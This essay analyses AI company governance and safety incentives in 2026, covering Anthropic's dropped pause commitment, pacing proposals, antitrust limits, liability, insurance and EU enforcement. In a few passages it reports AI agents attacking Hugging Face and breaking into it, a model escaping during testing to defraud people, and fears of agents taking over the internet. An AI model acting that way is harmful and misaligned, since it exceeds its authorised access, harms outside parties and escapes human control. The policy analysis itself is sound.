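Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, written when the company was worth about $4 billion, committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists what replaced it: a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and some safeguards that Anthropic now recommends for the whole industry instead of promising to adopt them itself.

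Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company stopped while the others continued. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material.

This condition is hard to apply because companies keep their best models secret for months. If two companies each believe they are second, neither has to pause. Anthropic's previous policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But directors chosen by the trust did not form a majority of the board until April, so the trust probably could not have blocked this change.

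Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* complains that the old policy could have stopped a release and the new one can only document it. Memorandum finds Kaplan's logic coherent but points out that participants in every arms race have reasoned the same way. Anthropic's openness about the change counts in its favour, since leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to honour would have misled people. But the old commitment was most valuable in the situation Kaplan described, where rivals kept going and pausing would hurt Anthropic. Without it, rivals also have less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, and judging by some of the race models, that expectation would have encouraged them to slow down.

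### Cases where caution cost Anthropic something

Anthropic still accepted delays for the sake of caution after the February change. It held back its most powerful model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. In early April it gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations, because the model could expose security flaws that attackers might use. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

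It is unclear how much of this cost Anthropic chose to bear. The US government barred the company from releasing Mythos to foreigners from 12 June until 30 June. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model. OpenAI later took a similar approach, giving selected organisations first access to GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic more clearly refused a customer in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to drop its restrictions on military use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei refused to drop the restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon,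 which it said contained similar limits.

The contract was small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 was earning $200 million in little more than a day. The designation could cost it much more, because it can also keep Claude out of work that other companies do for the military. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

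Anthropic warned in its listing documents that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa problems for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. A board would find the effects of government retaliation much harder to estimate than the cost of a delayed product.

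### September 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, after hundreds of its AI agents were involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by mid-August the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. The largest training run resumed later that month. OpenAI has since said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though how large a disadvantage is unclear.

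In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. On 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that the company would not list its shares in 2026. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, quotes him as saying it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of everything happening with safety.

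The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to leave enough time for safety work, and did not want them to stop training. His plan had three steps:

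1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that companies needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction, according to The Indian Express (2026). Loupia (2026) reports in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse the proposal.

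One objection was that a slowdown would suit Anthropic, because the leader stays in front if every company slows by the same amount. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and argues that the industry should not set its own pace. But Anthropic's advantage does not explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since they had more to gain from catching up. They may have been sincere, or they may have found it easy to agree because doing so did not commit anyone to slowing down.

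### One company lists and the other waits

Altman's safety explanation for postponing the listing was the third that OpenAI or press reports had given. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, traces the 2027 date to June, when Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI's finance chief had separately told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Stan notes that none of this makes the safety explanation false. But OpenAI gave up little in September beyond what it had already planned to give up, and it had raised $122 billion privately in March.

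Anthropic went ahead with its listing on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. The effect of a listing on safety is unclear, so the two decisions don't show that one company chose safety and the other chose money. A listed company has to report its results every quarter, and its staff can see each day how a delay affects their wealth. But Anthropic's founders control most of the votes, so public investors cannot force it to hurry, and the money it raised makes a delay easier to afford.

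The listing gives people a reason to look for a commercial motive behind Anthropic's warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as military use. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

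### The White House accord

On 29 September, six executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence": Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models:

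- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave,
- an internal team that tests those controls,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it, and it sets no limit on the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

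The accord therefore included Amodei's first step but not his second. The required board committee may also be less effective at companies such as Zuckerberg's and Musk's, where it would have to oversee the person who can decide who sits on the board.

### How competition law limits a joint slowdown

American law makes the second step risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, as Holland & Knight explains. Good intentions may not be enough. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. The court held that competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

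Congress has made some exceptions to antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies that register a joint research project avoid the usual triple damages, and requires courts to weigh the project's benefits against its harms. The Act suits joint safety research well, but its protection is partial, and an agreement to do less research looks very different from a joint research project.

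A company that slows down on its own does not break antitrust law, even if it hopes that rivals will follow. It may also let in outside evaluators and publish their findings. The legal risk comes from companies promising one another to slow down, but that promise is what would reassure a company worried about slowing down alone. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that rival developers could even discuss joint limits.

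Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but argue that a private agreement is the wrong way to slow it and that such an agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". To win, the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, rather than just voicing the same opinion in public.

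Altman said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, but AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to shut out new competitors. Critics such as David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, share this suspicion, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies would struggle to afford the rules Amodei wants. This is a fair worry about any agreement written by the largest companies, but it applies less to one that binds only companies at the frontier.

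### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was more explicit with investors about the limits of what it would do alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will admit evaluators, but that the rest of the slowdown must be industry-wide. He also thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also says it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build better AI. Combined with Mowshowitz's reading, this leaves little room for the company to slow down alone.

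Anthropic warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Two figures in the article suggest how expensive this could be. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, so a six-month gap between releases would leave it selling only older models, which now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, so a delay of that length could let a free alternative catch up.

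Besides warning shareholders that safety work could cause delays, Anthropic told them that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, which could lead to accidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. But they make it harder for shareholders to complain later that nobody told them caution could cost them money.

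### The November statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". Its signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while retreating from earlier commitments and racing towards AI that improves itself. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the organisers cited the fact that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in February. They also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

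One of the signers was Oliver Hart, the economist who helped develop the theory of amoral drift. Others wanted AI development to go faster, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival developer xAI. Their agreement shows that people who want AI to slow down are not the only ones who distrust Anthropic. It does not establish that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors.

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of decisions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's mission. The list included the February policy change, the company's spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. In reply, Amodei listed the Mythos delay, the clash with the Pentagon, support for California's safety law, strict filters on biology questions, and a refusal to sell to companies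 based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following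 them.

Critics thought this was too little. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company can check the original training date, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Anthropic had also released new versions of its main models in September and November, so the delay did not interrupt sales before the listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Investors evidently did not panic, but the rise does not show that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

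The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI might become dangerously capable six model generations after runaway self-improvement starts. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and six 90-day waits to almost a year and a half. These totals overstate the delay because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

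OpenAI responded within hours with its own essay. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and shared standards that would keep careful companies from falling behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have matched Anthropic's six-week delay.

### How outsiders rate the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known comparison of safety practice. For its July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on subjects including risk assessment, governance and plans for catastrophic risk. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The last column below shows who had control at the time.

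| Place | Company | Who had control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | A board that a trust had the power to dominate |
| 2 and 3 | OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation |
| 2 and 3 | Google DeepMind | A parent company, where two founders hold most votes |
| 4 | Meta | Its founder |
| 5 | DeepSeek | Its founder |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | A parent company |
| 7 | xAI | Its founder, through SpaceX |
| 8 | Z.ai | Founders and investors |
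| 9 | Mistral | Founders and investors |

Both companies with mission guardians ranked in the top three. Two companies chosen at random would both rank that high one time in twelve, so the pattern hints that governance affected the ranking, but it could easily be luck. Google DeepMind did about as well without a guardian.

The ratings also depend on disclosure, so a careful company that published little would score badly. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method does not suit companies that let anyone download their models.

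Changes over time fit the governance explanation less well. Anthropic also got a C+ in July 2025. That month, Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that a second group, SaferAI, had given Anthropic 35 out of 100, again the highest score. Over the following year, the trust's directors became a majority for the first time and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but its overall grade stayed the same. Meta, still under the same founder, rose two places in the July 2026 edition, while xAI fell three.

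### Whether governance form predicts conduct

The table compares the main decisions of 2026.

| Decision | Cost of caution | Who is known to have decided | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Avoided the risk of stopping alone | Management, with a board vote under its old rules | OpenAI and Google already allowed for rivals' conduct |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A $200 million contract, then the designation | Amodei | OpenAI made its own agreement |
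| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | Management, then the US government | OpenAI later released Astra in stages |
| OpenAI pauses training | Real, according to OpenAI, but of unknown size | Management | Anthropic called for everyone to slow down |
| OpenAI postpones its listing | Little beyond what it had already planned | Altman announced it | Anthropic listed |
| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | Amodei announced it | OpenAI called for shared limits |

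OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with mission guardians, made all of the costly decisions in the table. This is some evidence that governance matters, but chief executives announced most of these decisions, and there is no public sign that Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation forced any of them. The only known cases of a guardian holding up management are the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested or caused.

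The founders' beliefs may explain both how the companies are governed and how they behaved. People who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust and more likely to delay a model, so Anthropic might have behaved much the same under the same leaders if it had been an ordinary company. A better test of whether governance structures matter would be a company whose guardian and chief executive openly disagreed, and OpenAI in 2023 is the only example among frontier developers.

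Governance also doesn't explain some of the largest differences and similarities between the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both have guardians, but their dealings with the Pentagon ended differently. Companies with very different owners wrote similar exceptions for rivals' conduct and signed the same accord. OpenAI slowed its training after its own models had attacked another company, which might have frightened any board. For part of June, the government decided who could use Mythos.

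The public record is also incomplete, and could make companies seem more or less cautious than they are. Companies have good reason to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible and little reason to reveal that they overruled a worried researcher. But a board might cancel a dangerous project without telling anyone, because the announcement would show rivals what it had found.

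## Which reforms would change the incentives?

Chief executives announced most of the costly safety decisions of 2026, and no outsider had the power to require them. Most proposed reforms either make caution more financially rewarding for the people who own and run an AI developer, or give someone outside the company the power to require it.

### Safety-linked pay

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests using performance share units to give staff who hold shares a reason to care about more than the share price. A performance share unit is a promise of shares whose final number depends on results, usually over three years. Employees would receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

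A safety award that employees lose after a serious accident would have to be large to outweigh their gains from ordinary shares. Suppose a launch adds $10 billion to Anthropic's value and earns its average employee about $300,000, but also raises the chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points. The employee has a financial reason to oppose the launch only if 10% of the award exceeds $300,000, so the award must be worth more than $3 million. If half of such accidents come to light only after the award has paid out, it must be worth more than $6 million.

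A longer waiting period for pay would cover more accidents, but job candidates dislike waiting, and those who doubt the warnings about AI can join a rival with fewer conditions. Practice is moving slightly towards longer waits. A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026) reports that three-year awards are still standard for American executives, but that ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, now looks favourably on shares that vest over about five years without any performance target. Executives who have to hold shares for longer bear more of any delayed fall in the price, but still bear none of the harm to outsiders that never affects the price.

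Banks have the most experience with deferred pay. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain made them delay part of senior staff's bonuses, and in 2015 it extended clawback, the power to take back pay already received, to at least seven years. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna found that British banks took less risk after the deferral rule, but more of their executives left. In a theoretical model, Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp found that moderate deferral reliably makes managers more careful if they have good job offers elsewhere, but that very strict deferral makes managers less careful. AI researchers have excellent offers elsewhere, so moderate deferral might work for them.

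Clawback works only if someone discovers the harm and the board is willing to act. Wells Fargo's board took back tens of millions of dollars from two former executives, but only after regulators had fined the bank for accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission.

The hardest question is who would measure safety. Boards normally set executives' targets, and executives have most influence over their own pay when those targets are subjective. The legal scholars Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, which suggests that boards set easy ones. *Amoral Drift* therefore favors an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. But even an honest outside body could do damage with a bad measure. An award for no serious incidents, for example, gives staff a reason to hide them. It would be safer to reward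 things that outsiders can check before an accident, such as how quickly the company fixes weaknesses that evaluators find, though staff might then neglect weaknesses that nobody is looking for.

Pearl Meyer's *AI in Incentive Plans* found that 58 of about 2,500 companies that filed pay reports in 2026 included AI in executive pay, and their goals were mainly to adopt AI, save money or improve business results. One industrial company replaced a social and environmental target in its bonus plan with a target for using AI.

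### Mission-linked debt

A developer that borrows money can pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares, so fewer of them become superstakeholders. *Amoral Drift* describes two kinds of debt that would also make it expensive to abandon the company's mission. The legal scholar Dorothy Lund proposes bonds that the company does not have to repay if it meets its social goals. Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean propose debt that pays low interest but converts into shares if the founders give up the mission.

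Suppose a company is worth 1,000, owes 100 on convertible debt and has 90 shares, so its shareholders own 900. Abandoning the mission would raise the company's value to 1,100. With ordinary debt, the shareholders would then own 1,000 and gain 100. If the debt instead converts into 30 new shares, the company no longer owes the 100, but the original shareholders hold only 90 of the 120 shares:

$$1{,}100 \times \frac{90}{120} = 825$$

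The shareholders would lose 75 by abandoning the mission, so they keep it. But if abandoning it would raise the company's value above 1,200, they would come out ahead despite the dilution. The conversion must therefore dilute them more when they could gain more by abandoning the mission.

Few investors may want either kind of debt. The lender in the example accepts low interest as long as the company keeps to its mission, and receives shares worth 275 if it does not. A lender who cares only about money would therefore hope that the company abandons its mission. Lund's bonds are even harder to sell, because the buyer loses the whole loan if the company meets its goals. Buying one is close to making a donation, and OpenAI could not raise enough money from donations.

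Convertible debt in the same proportion to Anthropic's value at its listing would total about $150 billion, nearly twice what the listing raised. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic could at least offer such debt to ordinary savers, who are hard for a private startup to reach. Charities that receive its founders' shares might also buy some of the debt, but they would have to believe that lending to Anthropic does more good than their other projects.

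Companies in other industries already issue bonds whose interest rate rises if they miss an environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel missed its 2023 emissions target and had to pay an extra 0.25 percentage points in interest, a mild penalty compared with losing a quarter of the company. Loyalty to a mission is harder to measure than emissions, so a contract with an AI developer would need a clear trigger, such as abolishing the trust or releasing a model that no outsider had tested.

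### Liability

Liability makes owners take harm to outsiders into account, because the company has to pay for it. It works best when the harm is smaller than the company's value, because limited liability caps what the owners can lose.

Developers' incentives also depend on the liability standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge that by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If every developer skips the same precaution, a victim may struggle to show that any of them was negligent.

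*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against relying on lawsuits. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so they give other companies little guidance, and only about half of the money reaches victims. Ball's main objection is to holding developers liable when customers misuse a model. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company over a criminal's call, and Ball thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology. This comparison seems too generous to AI developers, since they can train a model to refuse a criminal's request. Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its own model escapes during testing and defrauds people, which is close to what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

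### Insurance

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. Suppose the company in the earlier launch example, which earns 100 unless there is a disaster, must insure against the full 2,000 of harm, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay. Without safety work, the chance of disaster is 10%, the premium is 200 and the owners expect to lose 110. With safety work costing 40, the chance falls to 1%, the premium falls to 20 and the owners expect

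$$0.99 \times 100 - 20 - 40 = +39$$

The owners now choose the safety work because they face the same costs as society. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the company did the work and charges 20 either way, the owners earn 70 by skipping it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares industries where insurance made companies more careful with those where it did not. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the paper gives examples both for and against insurance. The main insurer of American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for riskier ones. Insurance also seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but it sometimes seems to have made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution. Insurers generally make more effort to reduce risk when they have a few large policies against rare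 disasters, as they would with frontier AI.

Trout also asked whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could. Several startups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors to do so. Trout found little reason to think that the largest developers would be unable to pay ordinary claims, and concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. Anthropic's finances have since improved enormously, so the conclusion now fits the company better.

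If the companies can pay, something else must explain why they might take too little care. Trout points to the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the fact that rivals benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it. The study suggests that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Overconfidence also weakens liability, because the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on someone who does not expect an accident. Insurance has an advantage here because the premium is due every year, whatever the chief executive believes.

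Insurers seem reluctant to take on the job. Trout found that developers' existing policies probably covered most small claims but excluded many kinds of catastrophe. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies across 49 American states. Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models, but only up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

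Insurers worry most that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 related losses, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports.

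Trout would therefore require the few leading developers to hold at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. They could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. The government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would threaten to make commercial insurers provide joint cover if the developers refused. Members of a mutual share the cost of each other's accidents, so each developer would have a reason to check its rivals' precautions.

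The price of insurance alone would hardly slow the largest developers. Even a premium of 10% would cost $200 million a year, a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue. The insurer would have more influence if it could inspect the company and refuse cover until the company fixed a problem. The main objection is that insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes and few people who understand the models. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, but then the companies that want to release the models would be helping to judge how dangerous they are.

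### Licensing, EU rules and enforceable charters

The table compares three ways for someone outside the company to enforce safety.

| Reform | When it applies | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before the company trains or releases a model | A government agency | The agency may be slow or lack expertise |
| EU rules on risk management | Throughout a model's development and use | The European Commission's AI Office | The company does most of the assessment itself |
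| Enforceable charter | When the company breaks a written promise | An attorney general or other outsider with a right to sue | Companies must first agree to the promise |

Licensing can prevent a disaster too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In the early 1960s, American drug regulators kept the sedative thalidomide off the market while it caused thousands of birth defects elsewhere. But approval takes time, and people can die waiting for a useful drug. AI is harder to license than drugs because companies update models constantly. Ball notes that some earlier legal thresholds, based on the amount of computing used in training, would not have covered newer models that gained their abilities in other ways. Ball therefore prefers to regulate companies instead of individual models.

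*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how detailed such regulation should be. A specific rule, such as requiring a particular test, is easy to enforce but soon becomes outdated. A broad principle, such as requiring models to be safe, lasts longer but lets the company decide what it means. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, because regulators know too little to write good detailed rules, and adding rules as they learn more. This approach needs close supervision, because otherwise the regulator becomes another principal that depends on the company's own account of its conduct.

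The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% of annual revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's law. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a developer much more than the fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

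The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer and evaluate the model itself if the answers are not good enough. Both powers apply regardless of who controls the company, so the Act applies to Meta as well as Anthropic.

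Political pressure may make the Commission reluctant to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Most leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act. Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, though both must still obey the Act.

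Enforceable charters would address a different problem, which is that hardly anyone can sue when a company neglects its public purpose. The agreement behind Anthropic's trust has this problem too. *Amoral Drift* cites lawyers who advised the company as saying that Anthropic and sufficiently large groups of long-term stockholders can sue to enforce it. They might sue trustees who wasted money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allowed a dangerous but profitable release.

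A stronger charter would contain specific promises, such as not releasing a model until an independent evaluator has tested it, and would let an attorney general or another outsider enforce them. OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California do some of this. In Britain, the regulator of community interest companies, a legal form for social businesses, can remove their directors. An AI developer's charter would also have to stop the owners from deleting the promises or moving the company to a state that did not enforce them. Specific promises can become outdated, so someone independent would need the power to update them.

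### Whether guardians at one or two companies matter

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians at one or two developers will achieve little, because companies without guardians will take any profitable business that the others decline. The Pentagon quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI after Anthropic refused its terms, which fits this pattern except that OpenAI also has a guardian. The argument is weaker when no rival can yet offer the same thing. Anthropic held back Mythos, which gave trusted organisations time to fix security flaws before other developers caught up. A careful developer that is ahead of its rivals can therefore delay some harms, even if it cannot prevent them.

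The obvious remedy is a law that binds every developer, though Fried and Reiter concede that governments have limited ability to regulate technology that changes this quickly. Ball argues that private bodies could regulate it faster. As an example of government's difficulties, Ball notes that the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips had old computer systems and too little money, despite support from both parties.

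Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers at least once a year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that passed would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless the developers themselves had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition among the private bodies should encourage them to find cheaper and better ways of checking safety.

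Certifiers might also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments, partly because the banks selling them chose and paid the agencies. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But the government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that had certified most of the industry, since careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones.

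The plan is also voluntary, so it answers Fried and Reiter only if the most reckless developers join. They will join only if they fear lawsuits enough to accept an audit, so this kind of private regulation needs a credible threat of liability.
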